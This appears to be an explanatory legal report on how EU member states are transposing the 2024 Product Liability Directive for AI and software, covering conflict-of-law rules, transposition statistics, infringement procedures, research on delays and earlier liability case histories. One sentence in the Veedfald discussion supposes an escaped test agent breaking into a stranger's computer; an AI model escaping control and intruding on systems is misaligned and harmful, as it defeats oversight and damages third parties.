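In most member states, Article 5 of the Rome II Regulation determines which country's law governs a cross-border product liability claim. If the victim and the developer are based in the same country, that country's law applies. Otherwise the court considers, in order, the country where the victim habitually lives, the country where the victim acquired the product and the country where the damage occurred, and applies the law of the first one where the product was on sale. A developer that could not reasonably have foreseen sales in that country can insist on its own country's law. The court may also apply another country's law if the case has a manifestly closer connection with that country.

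Many AI services are sold across the EU from a single website, so the victim's home country will usually determine which law applies. Suppose that Ana and Jonas, who lives in Cologne, both use the January version of the insulin app, and that the same faulty update injures them on the same night in February. Jonas sues the American developer under the new German act, which gives him disclosure and the presumptions. Ana sues under her country's old act and may first have to argue that the app is a product. The same laws would apply if Jonas had been on holiday in Ana's country that night, or if Ana had been spending the weekend in Cologne.

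A developer cannot use its terms of service to apply a late country's law to consumers, because Rome II allows the parties to choose a law before the damage occurs only if all of them act commercially. Launching first in a late country does not help much either, because German law still applies to customers in Germany, and the new German act covers any launch after the cut-off.

Suing in another country's courts may not help Ana. If the developer had its seat in Berlin, she could sue it there, but the German judge would apply the law of Ana's country, including its rules on presumptions and the burden of proof. Rome II leaves other questions of evidence and procedure to the court's own law. It is unsettled whether a German judge would apply the new disclosure procedure to a claim under another country's older act.

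Courts in France, Spain, the Netherlands and a few other member states use the 1973 Hague convention instead of Rome II. The convention applies the law of the victim's home country only if that country has another link to the case, such as being the place of injury or purchase. Someone who lives in a late country, buys the app in Germany and suffers an overdose on holiday in Spain would normally have to rely on the late country's law in a court that applies Rome II, but could rely on Spanish law in a Spanish court.

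## Statistics and studies of how late EU countries usually are

The number of people in Ana's position depends on how many countries miss the December deadline and by how much. The Commission publishes figures on late transposition every year, and political scientists have debated its causes since the early 2000s.

In its Single Market Scoreboard for December 2025, the European Commission reported an average transposition deficit of 1.1% across the 27 member states. It counted 1,022 directives whose deadlines had passed, and 316 cases in which a country had not fully notified its national law. The average is low because most of those directives are years old and nearly every country transposed them long ago. For the seven directives with deadlines between September and November 2025, the deficit was 61.9%.

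Seven directives in 27 countries make 189 cases, of which 117 (61.9%) were in the backlog. Fewer than 1% of the directives accounted for more than a third of it. On 10 December 2026 the 2024 Directive will be as new as those seven were, so 61.9% is a much better guide to its first weeks than 1.1%.

The Commission's totals also give a rough idea of how fast countries catch up. In the year to November 2025, 33 directives fell due. Leaving out the newest seven, 26 had deadlines that had passed three to twelve months earlier, which required 702 national laws across the 27 countries. The total backlog, again leaving out the newest seven, was 199 laws. Even if all 199 belonged to those 26 directives, at most 28% of the 702 laws were still missing. So more than half of the countries that miss a typical deadline seem to finish within the following year. The comparison is loose because it uses different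 groups of directives, and some may have been easier to implement.

During 2025 the number of overdue directives rose in 23 member states, and the number of states meeting the 1% ceiling that EU leaders set in 2007 fell from 22 to 13. Spain had 27 overdue directives, Poland 21 and Portugal 20, while Denmark and Slovakia had five each.

The scoreboard will be slow to include the 2024 Directive. The next edition counts directives due by 30 November 2026, according to The Portugal Brief's *Brussels Fires Twelve Legal Warnings at Portugal in a Week* (2026), and the 2024 Directive is due nine days later. If the Commission keeps to its usual dates, it will first count missing product liability laws in December 2027, so countries that were only a few months late will not appear in the figures.

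### Why the average delay is a poor forecast

Overdue directives were 9.7 months late on average in December 2025. The Commission calculates this average from the laws still missing on one particular day, so it leaves out every country that finished on time and every late country that has since caught up. Adding 9.7 months to the new deadline gives late September 2027, but that isn't a reliable estimate of when a late country will be ready.

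The average age of open cases can be much higher than the average delay, as an invented example shows. Suppose one directive falls due every month and ten countries miss each deadline. Nine of them finish two months late, and the tenth finishes five years late. The average delay is 7.8 months, although the usual delay is two. On any given day, 18 quick cases are open, with an average age of one month, and 60 slow ones, with an average age of 30 months. The average age of all open cases is therefore about 23 months, three times the average delay.

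If new cases arrive at a steady rate and each lasts a time T, the average age of the open cases is E[T²] / (2·E[T]), where E means the average. Squaring T gives the slowest countries extra weight. The average age can also understate delays, because open cases will be older by the time they close and a burst of new deadlines adds many young cases. Such a burst happened in 2025, when the average fell from 11.9 months to 9.7 while the backlog grew. The Commission attributes the fall partly to countries clearing very old directives and partly to the many deadlines late in the year.

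Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein belong to the European Free Trade Association (EFTA) and follow Single Market rules through the Agreement on the European Economic Area. Norway's average delay rose from 16.6 months to 34.9 in 2025 even though it cut its overdue directives from ten to six, presumably because it finished the newer ones and left the old ones. The three countries together had a transposition deficit of 1.0%, with Iceland the highest at 1.5%. They also face an extra delay because a directive binds them only after it has been added to the Agreement, a step the 2024 Directive will have to go through too.

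The Commission's other average, 15.2 months, is the length of its proceedings against countries for late transposition. It has the same defect, since it was around 18 months in 2023 and 2024 and fell mainly because the Commission opened 257 new proceedings. It also includes time after a country has sent in its law, because a case stays open while officials check whether that law is complete. In December 2025, 576 cases were open but only 316 laws were missing or partial, so in at least 260 cases the country had told the Commission that its transposition was complete.

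A proper forecast would need data tracking all 27 countries from the deadline until the last one finishes. The Commission does not publish this data, but part of it can be reconstructed from its letters to late governments.

### How many countries missed recent deadlines

Some weeks after a deadline, the Commission sends a letter of formal notice to every member state that has not notified complete transposition. The table gives the number of letters for eleven substantial directives. Most of the counts come from European Commission announcements titled *Commission takes action to ensure complete and timely transposition of EU directives*. The consumer credit list comes from Cyprus News Agency's *EU infringements against Cyprus on tax and consumer credit agreements*, the right to repair count from The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms*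 (2026), and the gas and hydrogen entry from Banks (2026), *EU Sends Formal Notices to 26 States Over Directive Transposition*.

| Subject of the directive | Deadline | States sent letters | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy efficiency | 11 October 2025 | 26 | European Commission |
| Consumer credit | 20 November 2025 | 23 | Cyprus News Agency |
| Bank supervision | 10 January 2026 | 22 | European Commission |
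| Electronic evidence in criminal cases | 18 February 2026 | 22 | European Commission |
| Consumer empowerment (green claims, durability) | 27 March 2026 | 20 | European Commission |
| Abusive lawsuits against journalists and campaigners | 7 May 2026 | 14 | European Commission |
| Single permit for non-EU workers | 21 May 2026 | 17 | European Commission |
| Environmental crime | 21 May 2026 | 23 | European Commission |
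| Energy performance of buildings | 29 May 2026 | 27 | European Commission |
| Right to repair | 31 July 2026 | 18 | The Brussels Times |
| Gas and hydrogen markets | 5 August 2026 | 26 | Banks |

The letters total 238, or nearly 22 per directive. About four countries in five missed the average deadline, and the share is slightly higher after allowing for Denmark and Ireland, which do not take part in some of the EU's justice and migration laws. Far fewer countries are late with small technical directives. The European Commission wrote to only three states about new testing protocols for plant varieties, and only three missed the deadline on cobalt in toys.

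A government that has passed most of a directive gets the same letter as one that has passed none of it, because the Commission treats partial notification as late. The European Commission's *July infringements package* (2026) shows this with a directive on reporting requirements. After the directive fell due, states that had notified nothing received letters in January. Cyprus, Malta and Finland received theirs in July, after the Commission had examined their measures and found them insufficient. The table therefore overstates how many countries had no new law. It may also understate how many were incomplete, because the Commission finds some of the gaps later.

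Consumer credit is the most useful of the eleven for comparison with product liability, because it also gives individuals rights against private companies and because there is a later count of the states that were late. *Bruxelas dá dois meses a Portugal e outros 15 membros* (Jornal Económico, 2026) reported that the Commission, after sending letters to 23 states, moved to the next stage on 1 October 2026 against the 16 that had still not notified full transposition. More than ten months after the deadline, 59% of member states were therefore still late, compared with the scoreboard's estimated maximum of 28% for directives three to twelve months past their deadlines. Transposition has been far slower for consumer credit than for the typical directive, perhaps partly because it requires governments to rewrite detailed consumer contract law.

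Bank supervision appears to have gone faster. By the same date, the Commission had sent second warnings to six of the original 22 countries, according to The Portugal Brief. The other 16 had not necessarily finished, since the Commission may still have been checking what they had sent.

Portugal received a letter over all eleven directives. Finland and Sweden appear on nine of the ten complete lists of recipients, despite their reputation for obeying EU law. They miss deadlines about as often as Portugal but finish much sooner, and in December 2025 Finland had only six overdue directives and Sweden nine. Italy appears on just three lists. Its parliament regularly passes a law authorising the government to transpose a batch of directives by decree, which avoids a separate parliamentary procedure for each one.

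### What happens to a country that is late

The letter gives a government two months to reply. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the Commission can issue a reasoned opinion, which formally states that the country is in breach and gives it another two months to comply. After that, the Commission can take the country to the Court of Justice.

Each stage usually takes longer than the minimum. Spain and Malta had until 24 December 2024 to raise the thresholds that define small companies in accounting law, a simple adjustment for inflation. According to the European Commission's *January infringements package*, the Commission sent them letters on 31 January 2025 and reasoned opinions on 17 July 2025, then decided in January 2026 to take them to court. By then the deadline had passed 13 months earlier, and the Court's own procedure was still to come.

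The Commission has recently sent its first letters five to twelve weeks after the deadline. Its letters on bank supervision, for example, went out on 27 March, eleven weeks after the deadline, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Commission opens infringement procedures against member states* (2026). If this pattern holds, governments without a product liability law can expect a letter between mid-January and early March 2027.

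Only the Court can impose a fine. For most breaches, the Commission must win one case and then, if the country still does not comply, bring a second. When a government fails to notify transposition, Article 260(3) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU allows the Commission to ask for a fine in the first case. Even so, fines are rare and late. Of the 71 cases the Commission referred to the Court in 2025, 20 included a request for a fine (Bonini, 2026, *In 2025, the EU launched 552 infringement procedures*).

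Germany had to protect whistleblowers by December 2021, but its law took effect in July 2023. The Court of Justice fined it €34 million in March 2025, 20 months after the law took effect. The fine went to the EU budget, so a German employee who had lost a job in 2022 for reporting a crime got nothing from it. Ana would also get nothing from a fine on her government.

In the European Commission's *Simplification, Implementation and Enforcement* (2025), President von der Leyen wrote that 95% of cases ended before referral to the Court. The threat evidently has some effect, but a government can be a year late and still avoid referral.

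### What researchers have found about the causes

The best-known study, *Complying with Europe* (Falkner, Treib, Hartlapp and colleagues, 2005), measured when each country's law became essentially correct, a stricter test than notification. It followed six labour directives, including those on working time, parental leave and part-time work, in the 15 countries that were then members, and drew on interviews with about 180 officials, trade unionists and employers' representatives. In roughly two-thirds of the 90 cases, the country needed at least two years beyond the deadline to meet this test.

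Falkner and colleagues found that "misfit", the distance between a directive and the law already in place, explained little of the delay on its own, although many scholars at the time thought it was the cause. Some governments took years over trivial changes, while others made large ones without fuss. The researchers instead grouped countries by how they usually handled directives. In Denmark, Finland and Sweden, respect for EU law usually outweighed domestic objections. In a group that included Germany, the Netherlands and Spain, the result depended on whether the directive suited the government and the main interest groups. In France, Greece and Portugal, among others, the administration often did nothing until the Commission intervened. Twenty years later Portugal still fits its group, but in December 2025 Greece had only ten overdue directives and Spain had the most of any country.

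*Surviving the Deadline* (Mastenbroek, 2003) used survival analysis, which estimates how long something is likely to last while properly accounting for cases that have not yet ended. This method suits the problem with the 9.7-month average. Nearly 60% of the directives in the study reached Dutch law late, even though the Netherlands has a capable civil service. The type of national instrument affected the timing, because an act of parliament goes through more stages than a minister's order.

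Kaeding (2006), in *Determinants of Transposition Delay in the European Union*, studied transport directives in nine member states between 1995 and 2004 and linked delay to features of the directive and to national politics, such as the timing of general elections. A later article by Kaeding treated short and long delays as separate outcomes, because a factor that makes a country miss the deadline may not keep it late for years. Finland and Sweden fit that distinction well. Haverland and Romeijn (2007), in *Do Member States Make European Policies Work?*, examined social policy in five countries and found that the need to coordinate several ministries slowed transposition.

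Researchers disagree most about the effect of discretion, meaning how much a directive leaves each country to decide. *The Paradox of Compliance* (Thomson, Torenvlied and Arregui, 2007) used data on what each government had wanted during negotiations, and found that governments that disliked a directive were more likely to break it if it left them little discretion. But more discretion also went with longer delays, presumably because there was more to argue about at home. Others have argued that discretion should shorten delays, since a government can fit the rules to its existing law. *Comparing Transposition in the 27 Member States of the EU* (Steunenberg and Toshkov, 2009) tested discretion together with legal fit after the EU's eastern enlargement, and later work has not settled the question.

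Studies also disagree about whether some countries are worse than others at complying with EU law. Thomson and colleagues found no country effects once they took preferences and discretion into account. Börzel, Hofmann, Panke and colleagues (2010), in *Obstinate and Inefficient*, found large ones in a dataset of more than 6,300 violations. Powerful states broke the rules most, and small states with efficient bureaucracies did best. The difference may come from the data. Thomson and colleagues looked at a limited set of directives that governments had fought over, while Börzel and colleagues counted the breaches that the Commission chose to pursue, in every policy area. Another reason for caution is that failure to notify and the length of the delay need not have the same causes, so König and Luetgert (2009), in *Troubles with Transposition?*, modelled them separately.

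Researchers differ on why infringement cases have fallen. In *Why Noncompliance* (2021), Börzel argued that violations have declined since the 1990s, although the EU has gained many members and laws. In *Where Have the Guardians Gone?* (2023), Kelemen and Pavone reported that between 2004 and 2018 the number of infringement cases the Commission opened fell by 67% and the number it sent to the Court fell by 87%. From interviews with officials, they concluded that the Commission's leaders had held back to keep governments' support for their legislative proposals.

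Single Market infringement cases, excluding late transposition, fell by 21% in five years. The European Commission attributes this mainly to informal talks with governments before a case begins, while the European Parliament's *Monitoring the application of European Union law in 2023, 2024 and 2025* (2026) expresses "strong concern" about the Commission's reluctance to litigate. This dispute matters less for missed deadlines, because the Commission opens those cases almost routinely. The number of them open rose by 15% in 2025.

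### Which causes apply to product liability

Parliamentary involvement is the clearest obstacle. Product liability is in a statute in Germany, Austria and Ireland and in the civil code in France and the Netherlands, so in most countries a minister cannot change it alone. An election or a collapsed coalition can therefore stop the bill, regardless of the directive's content. The small number of ministries involved should help a little, since the justice ministry usually takes the lead and has fewer others to consult than it would on a subject like energy efficiency.

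Some parts of the directive fit existing national law better than others. Every member state has had a product liability law based on the 1985 Directive for decades, and treating software as a product takes a few lines of legislation. Court-ordered disclosure is harder, because in countries where judges have little power to make a party hand over documents, it means changing the rules of civil procedure, which judges and lawyers may resist. If a government passed only the easy parts by the deadline, the Commission would still count it as late.

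The 2024 Directive gives countries little discretion, which should make transposition relatively quick. The most important choice it leaves them is whether to keep the development risk defence. But if Thomson and colleagues are right, governments that dislike a provision and have no room to soften it will be tempted to transpose it badly.

The directive is complex, and the European Parliament says that complexity and ambiguous drafting raise the risk of delay. This is a political judgment, not a measurement, but the contrast between the rules on cobalt in toys and consumer credit is consistent with it. Workload probably matters too. Justice ministries also had two other substantial directives to handle in 2026. Fourteen countries missed the deadline for the one on abusive lawsuits, and 23 missed the deadline for the one on environmental crime.

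The recent directives most similar to the 2024 Directive are the four on consumer credit, consumer empowerment, the right to repair and abusive lawsuits, which all concern the rights of private people or the conduct of civil cases. Between 14 and 23 states were late with each. A fifth directive, on financial services sold at a distance, resulted in letters to 21 states, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU unveils latest infringement package* (2026). None of the five is about liability for accidents, so the member states' record on earlier liability directives is a closer comparison, though an older one.

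### What the notification figures miss

A directive drops out of a country's transposition deficit once the country notifies a law, even if the law is defective. The Commission tracks such defects separately through its conformity deficit, the share of directives that it believes a country has transposed incorrectly. This also averaged 1.1% in December 2025. Hungary had the highest figure, followed by Italy and Poland. Italy has a good record in the table because its laws arrive early, but they are more often wrong.

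The conformity figure is probably too low, because the Commission is still checking many national laws and only the Court can rule definitively that one is wrong. The checks can take years. In July 2026 the Commission sent Finland a letter about mistakes in its waste law, six years after the directive's deadline. The same day, it sent letters to Latvia, Lithuania, Hungary and Slovakia over drinking water rules due in January 2023. Some mistakes are omissions, as in Slovakia's rules on plastic waste, which did not oblige tobacco producers to pay for collecting their waste and left out the costs of cleaning up litter.

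Something similar could happen in product liability. An act might copy the new definition of a product but leave out the presumption for technically complex cases, or it might let courts refuse disclosure whenever a company invokes trade secrets. The government would notify the act as complete, but on that point victims of AI systems would be as badly off as in a country with no new act, possibly for much longer. Single Market cases about wrong transposition and application had been open for 44.5 months on average in December 2025, and countries that lost in Court took 64 months on average to comply. Both averages have the weaknesses already described, but such a defect is unlikely to disappear within two or three years. The Commission opened 92 new cases for incorrect transposition in the year to November 2025, up from 40 the year before.

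Even a correct law can have little effect. Falkner, Treib and Holzleithner (2008), in *Compliance in the Enlarged European Union*, studied labour and equality rules in the Czech Republic, Hungary, Slovakia and Slovenia. They found that laws which looked adequate on paper often went unenforced because inspectorates were weak and few people went to court, a pattern they called the world of dead letters. Zhelyazkova, Kaya and Schrama (2016), in *Decoupling Practical and Legal Compliance*, likewise separated legal from practical compliance, which countries can combine in different ways. The European Parliament has asked the Commission to stop relying on "formalistic, procedural monitoring" and to look at whether EU law achieves its aims.

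Product liability has no inspectorate to enforce it and depends on injured people who know they have a claim, can pay a lawyer and are willing to sue a technology company for what may be a modest sum. No deadline covers whether they sue, so a country can have a perfect record on the scoreboard even if no claim over a defective AI system has reached its courts.

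## Case histories of earlier civil liability directives

After a national law takes effect, injured people still have to use it and judges have to interpret it, which can take longer than passing it. The histories of three older directives give some idea of how long this takes. They are the 1985 Directive, the Damages Directive, which helps victims of cartels, and the Representative Actions Directive, which allows consumer organisations to sue on behalf of a group.

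### Transposing the 1985 Directive

The European Community had twelve members when the deadline for implementing the 1985 Directive passed on 30 July 1988. The record is unusually complete because an annex to the European Commission's 1999 consultation paper, *Liability for defective products*, lists when each country's law took effect.

| Country | Law in force | Months after the deadline |
|---|---|---|
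| United Kingdom | 1 March 1988 | on time |
| Italy | 24 May 1988 | on time |
| Greece | 1988, day not given | 5 at most |
| Denmark | 10 June 1989 | 10 |
| Portugal | 21 November 1989 | 16 |
| Germany | 1 January 1990 | 17 |
| Netherlands | 1 November 1990 | 27 |
| Belgium | 1 April 1991 | 32 |
| Luxembourg | 2 May 1991 | 33 |
| Ireland | 16 December 1991 | 41 |
| Spain | 8 July 1994 | 71 |
| France | 23 May 1998 | 118 |

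The median delay was 22 months. Luxembourg's date may be a misprint for 1989, when its parliament passed the law; if so, the median is about 17 months. A year after the deadline, seven or eight of the twelve countries still had no law in force. The recent record on consumer credit is similar, with 59% of states late after ten months.

The Commission took France to court in November 1991. Advocate General Tesauro advised the judges to uphold the complaint, because the French government admitted the breach and said only that a bill was before the National Assembly (*Opinion of Advocate General Tesauro*, 1992). The European Court of Justice upheld it in January 1993 (*Commission of the European Communities v French Republic*, 1993). France took another five years and four months to pass a law.

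The delay also moved the cut-off date for the products covered. According to the French lawyer Honig (1999), in *France enacts the 1985 Product Liability Directive*, the act applied only to products put into circulation after 21 May 1998. A drill sold in Paris in 1990 should have come under the new regime, but it stayed under the older French rules for as long as anyone used it. The same was true of nearly ten years' worth of products, and the act did not help the people they injured.

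The French law also incorrectly covered property damage below the €500 threshold and made suppliers liable in the same way as manufacturers. The Court ruled against France in April 2002, but France kept the rule on suppliers. In March 2006, more than 17 years after the deadline, the Court ordered it to pay €31,650 for each further day of delay, as reported in Agence Europe's *France must conform with first Court ruling on “strict product liability” regulation* (2006). Both mistakes favoured victims, so companies went without the uniform rules they had been promised.

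### Claims and rulings under the 1985 Directive

In 1995 the Commission found very little national case law and blamed late implementation. One Portuguese claim from that year failed partly because of the cut-off. A judge refused to apply the national act to a vehicle damaged by fire because the act, in force since November 1989, did not yet apply when the vehicle entered circulation. (The act did not cover damage to the defective product itself either.)

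Late implementation only partly explains why some countries had few court decisions under the Product Liability Directive. The European Commission's *Application of Directive 85/374 on Liability for Defective Products* (2001) lists two reported decisions in Italy and three in the United Kingdom, although both had transposed the directive on time. It lists none in Greece, about 30 in Germany and 19 in Portugal. The Commission heard that claimants often preferred older contract or fault-based law, which lawyers knew better and which could cover pain and suffering, small losses and damage to the product itself. German judges had also developed ordinary fault-based law until it came close to liability without fault. German and Dutch insurers said that 90% of claims were settled, and settlements leave no ruling for others to rely on.

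A contractor for the European Commission's *Evaluation of Council Directive 85/374/EEC of 25 July 1985* (2018) searched national case law and found 798 product liability claims in the courts between 2000 and 2016. The yearly number rose from 30 to 59, or about two for each of the 28 member states in 2016. Claimants won roughly 60% of the cases. The Commission warned that the search was probably incomplete because national databases differ in coverage.

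Disputes that never reached a court are harder to count. The evaluation found that 32% of claims ended in court, 46% in direct negotiation and most of the rest in arbitration, mediation or similar procedures. If 32% of disputes reach a court, the 798 court claims imply about 2,500 disputes over 17 years. If only 10% do, as the insurers' figure suggests, the total is closer to 8,000, which is still fewer than 500 a year across the Union. Both estimates are approximate because they combine figures from different samples.

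The contractor found only one claim about lost data. A Bulgarian consumer sought about €800 for files on a faulty external hard disk and lost the case because he could not prove that the files had been on the disk. The 2024 Directive would cover the loss, but its presumptions concern the defect and the causal link, so he would still have to prove the damage. Someone whose AI agent has deleted a folder could also have trouble proving what it contained.

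The Court of Justice first ruled on the content of the 1985 Directive in a case against the United Kingdom, which had implemented it on time. According to Hansard (1990), the record of the British Parliament, the Commission sent the United Kingdom a reasoned opinion in July 1990 over its 1987 act. The dispute was about the wording of the development risk defence. It ended nearly seven years later with *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (European Court of Justice, 1997), in which the Court found no breach. One reason, according to the summary *Commission v United Kingdom (Judgment)*, was that the act had an overriding provision on how courts should interpret it. Bruder's remark that the Court decided no case in the first ten years is therefore true only of questions from national judges.

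The first such question came from Denmark. In November 1990 Henning Veedfald was due to receive a kidney from his brother at a public hospital near Århus. Staff flushed the kidney with a defective fluid made in another hospital's dispensary, which made the kidney unusable. Veedfald lost in the regional court in September 1997. The Danish Supreme Court referred the case to the European Court of Justice in May 1999, and the European Court ruled in *Veedfald* in May 2001, almost 13 years after the deadline. The European Court took two of the ten and a half years between the operation and its ruling.

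The county that ran both hospitals argued that the fluid had never entered circulation because it had never left the county's control. The Court disagreed, because a patient has to enter the hospital's sphere of control to be treated. It also held that the activity was still economic even though it was publicly funded.

*Veedfald* could help someone harmed by a grandfathered chatbot if the developer argued that the model had never left its hands, because chatbot users have to go to the developer's servers much as patients have to go to a hospital. It gives stronger support to a patient harmed by a public hospital's own triage model if the hospital claims that it was not acting commercially. The judgment is less helpful to a stranger whose computer an escaped test agent breaks into, because the Court accepted that the 1985 Directive does not cover uses contrary to the producer's intention,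 for example before manufacture is complete.

Cases became more frequent after *Veedfald*. The Court issued six rulings on the directive between 2006 and 2010, and the number of claims rose in countries including Austria, France, Germany and Poland, according to a Commission report summarised on Parltrack, a site that follows EU legislation.

### The Damages Directive and the truck cartel

Directive 2014/104, the Damages Directive, makes it easier for people and firms to claim compensation from companies that broke competition law. Its tools are similar to those of AI liability rules. It introduced rules on disclosure of evidence and a presumption that cartels cause harm, and it let national courts estimate a loss that the claimant cannot calculate. Member states had until 27 December 2016 to change their law, and Spain did so five months late.

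Both that delay and the age of the cartel mattered in a Spanish case. Volvo, DAF Trucks and other manufacturers had coordinated truck prices from 1997 to 2011, and the Commission announced its decision against them in July 2016. A buyer identified as RM, who had bought three trucks in 2006 and 2007, sued in León in April 2018. The commercial court applied the new Spanish rules, presumed that the cartel had caused harm and awarded 15% of the purchase price. On appeal, the manufacturers objected that the cartel had ended before the directive existed.

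The Damages Directive prohibits countries from applying its substantive rules retroactively. Its other rules may apply to old cartels, but only in lawsuits brought after 26 December 2014. The dispute was therefore about which rules were substantive. The European Court of Justice's press release on the ruling, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-267/20* (2022), goes through the three rules that the León court had used.

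The time limit for suing was substantive, because it extinguishes the claim. The new limit could still apply if the old one had not run out by the transposition deadline. Spain's old limit was one year from the day the victim knew the relevant facts. The Court considered that this year began only in April 2017, when the Commission published a summary that identified the cartel's members and products precisely. The new five-year limit therefore applied to RM's claim.

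The power to estimate the loss was procedural because it only relaxed the standard of proof. RM sued after December 2014, so the judge in León could use that power.

The Court normally treats rules on the burden of proof as procedural, but it held that the presumption of harm was substantive because it directly affects whether the company is liable. The existence of a cartel triggers the presumption, and this cartel had ended before the transposition deadline, so RM could not rely on the presumption.

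The owner of an old truck could benefit from part of the earlier directive, but the 2024 Directive has no such division, so the user of a grandfathered app cannot benefit from any of it, however late they sue.

The ruling is more useful for gap products. If a parliament passes its act late and a developer objects to applying it retroactively, the developer will probably argue that the presumptions of defect and causation are substantive, and the Court's reasoning supports that. Court-ordered disclosure looks procedural and should be easier to apply to an earlier accident. But the Court compared the cartel's dates with the EU deadline, not the date of Spain's late law. A gap product's launch and accident both come after the deadline, so Ana could argue that applying the presumptions to her claim is not retroactive. The truck case does not settle this, because the cartel had ended years before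 the deadline and the Court did not have to decide how to treat events in the five months between the deadline and the Spanish act.

One of the new presumptions may also help the claimant because of when it is triggered. It applies when a defendant fails to disclose evidence during the lawsuit, which may well begin after the national act is in force.

The answer on old cartels came 66 months after the deadline and more than four years after RM sued, and the case then went back to the appeal court in León. Rizzuto points out in *Volvo and DAF Trucks* that by then national courts were facing growing numbers of such claims and urgently needed the clarification. Most of those claimants had an advantage that Ana lacks, because they were bringing "follow-on" claims, which rely on a competition authority's finding that a cartel existed. Product liability has no equivalent authority, although a regulator's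 finding that an AI system broke a mandatory safety rule could serve a similar purpose.

### Group claims under the Representative Actions Directive

Many harms from AI systems will be too small to justify individual lawsuits. If an update deletes ten thousand people's photographs, few of them will hire a lawyer to claim the cost of recovering the files, but a consumer organisation could sue for all of them. Directive 2020/1828, the Representative Actions Directive, requires every member state to allow such claims, including in product liability cases.

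The deadline for transposing the Representative Actions Directive was 25 December 2022, and the rules were to apply six months later. *European Commission Takes Action for Failing to Implement Representative Actions Directive* (2023), from EAPIL, an association of private international law scholars, reported that many countries had missed the deadline, including Germany, Denmark, Belgium and Ireland. Nearly two years after the deadline, Cullen International's *Have member states transposed the EU collective redress rules* (2024) found that Bulgaria, France and Spain, among the 17 countries surveyed, still had no law. Bulgaria's took effect in February 2026, 37 months late, according to BEUC, the umbrella organisation of European consumer groups.

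Only Spain was left. The Spanish parliament set a deadline of 24 March 2025 for amendments to its bill and had postponed it 53 times by September 2026, according to BEUC's *From collective harm to redress* (2026), although the bill was formally under an urgent procedure. BEUC attributes the delay to political disagreement over outside funding of lawsuits and over an opt-out model, in which a claim includes every affected consumer who does not withdraw. The Commission sent Spain its first letter in January 2023 but did not send a reasoned opinion until 29 April 2026.

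Even countries that have transposed the Representative Actions Directive have seen few claims. Baker McKenzie (2025) reported only a limited number across the EU by November 2025. Azar-Baud (2025), in *Implementation of the Representative Actions Directive across the European Union*, compared the national laws and questioned whether they would change much in practice.

One problem is that group claims move slowly. Eleven countries, including Germany, Ireland and Italy, have a separate stage at which a judge decides whether a group claim may go ahead. In the Netherlands, which has had its own collective action law since 2020, this stage takes 554 days on average before the court considers the merits. In Slovenia, an organisation's claim against a bank over loan interest failed at this stage almost four years after it was filed.

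The claims so far also give some idea of what an AI case might look like. The French association CLCV sued the carmaker Stellantis over defective Takata airbags in December 2025, about three years after the directive's deadline, and sued BMW and Volkswagen in June 2026. These cases concern an ordinary product defect that affected many owners. A Dutch foundation announced a claim against Snapchat in June 2026 over addictive design, among other things. In Germany, a consumer organisation sued Amazon for adding advertisements to Prime Video and reducing its quality, which affected about 17 million customers. The Bavarian Supreme Court dismissed the claim in July 2026, 43 months after the deadline, and the organisation has appealed.

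Victims in a country without group claims may be able to join one elsewhere. In July 2026 the Amsterdam District Court admitted a claim on behalf of around 700 victims of an alleged gold investment fraud and included about 161 people in Belgium unless they opted out. For AI injuries, each victim's rights would still normally depend on the law of the victim's own country, so a judge might find it hard to treat people covered by 27 sets of rules as one group.

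### The delays compared

| | 1985 Directive | Damages Directive | Representative Actions Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | July 1988 | December 2016 | December 2022 |
| Delay of a late country | France, 118 months | Spain, 5 months | Spain, over 44 months and unfinished in September 2026 |
| An early national case | Portuguese judgment on a burnt vehicle, 82 months | León truck claim filed, 15 months | German judgment on Prime Video, 43 months |
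| Court of Justice ruling on content | British case, 106 months; *Veedfald*, 153 months | *Volvo and DAF Trucks*, 66 months | none in BEUC's September 2026 round-up |

All the delays run from the transposition deadline. France was the last country to transpose the 1985 Directive. Spain transposed the Damages Directive five months late, but other countries may have taken longer. The national cases are early examples and may not be the earliest.

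A country's delay on one directive does not reliably predict its delay on the next. Spain was 71 months late with one directive, five months late with the next and more than 44 months late with the one after that. The delays after the 1985 directive are also probably longer than those to expect now, because most countries then had to introduce a new principle of liability, whereas every member state now has an act to amend. The Commission can also now seek a fine in its first case against a country, which it could not do against France in 1991. But after more than three years it had not yet taken Spain to court over group claims.

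The figures for how long a Court ruling took come from only two directives, and the wait for the first answer to a national judge was more than twice as long under one as under the other. The number of claims may explain part of the difference. Truck buyers sued in large numbers, so the question of which old cases the law covered soon came up, whereas product liability produced a few dozen court claims a year. Claims over a widely used AI system that injured many people at once would more closely resemble the truck litigation.

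For the same reason, the 798 claims are a weak guide to how many AI claims to expect. Claimants in those years also sued under the old, less generous rules, and most of the cases concerned raw materials, medicines, vehicles and machinery. The time courts need is less likely to change. Veedfald was injured 17 months after Denmark's law took effect, so he did not have to wait for transposition, but he still waited more than a decade for a ruling from the Court of Justice in Luxembourg.

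## Where each country stands at the December 2026 deadline

Hungary, Lithuania, Croatia and Germany have adopted laws in time for 9 December 2026. About 22% of the EU's people live in these four countries. A few other parliaments may have finished during the autumn, but France and Spain, which had published no draft by August, will almost certainly be late.

Reed Smith's August client alert is the latest survey of all 27 countries. Three countries had finished, twelve had prepared drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no known progress. Drug & Device Law Blog (2026) repeated these figures in September. According to Januschewsky, Germany has since published its act and Austria now has a draft. The table combines Reed Smith's survey with Januschewsky's account and dates each entry. Populations are rounded official figures for January 2025.

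| Group | Country | People (millions) | Date | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law ready | Hungary | 9.5 | 16 December 2025 | Act adopted |
| Law ready | Lithuania | 2.9 | 25 June 2026 | Act adopted |
| Law ready | Croatia | 3.9 | 7 July 2026 | Amendments adopted |
| Law ready | Germany | 83.6 | 27 October 2026 | Act published |
| Bill in parliament | Netherlands | 18.0 | August 2026 | Adoption expected in autumn |
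| Bill in parliament | Slovakia | 5.4 | August 2026 | Adoption expected in autumn |
| Draft only | Austria | 9.2 | 4 December 2026 | Consultation over, no government bill |
| Draft only | Belgium | 11.9 | August 2026 | Draft prepared |
| Draft only | Cyprus | 1.0 | August 2026 | Draft prepared |
| Draft only | Czech Republic | 10.9 | August 2026 | Draft prepared |
| Draft only | Denmark | 6.0 | August 2026 | Draft prepared |
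| Draft only | Finland | 5.6 | August 2026 | Draft prepared |
| Draft only | Italy | 58.9 | August 2026 | Draft prepared |
| Draft only | Poland | 36.5 | August 2026 | Draft prepared |
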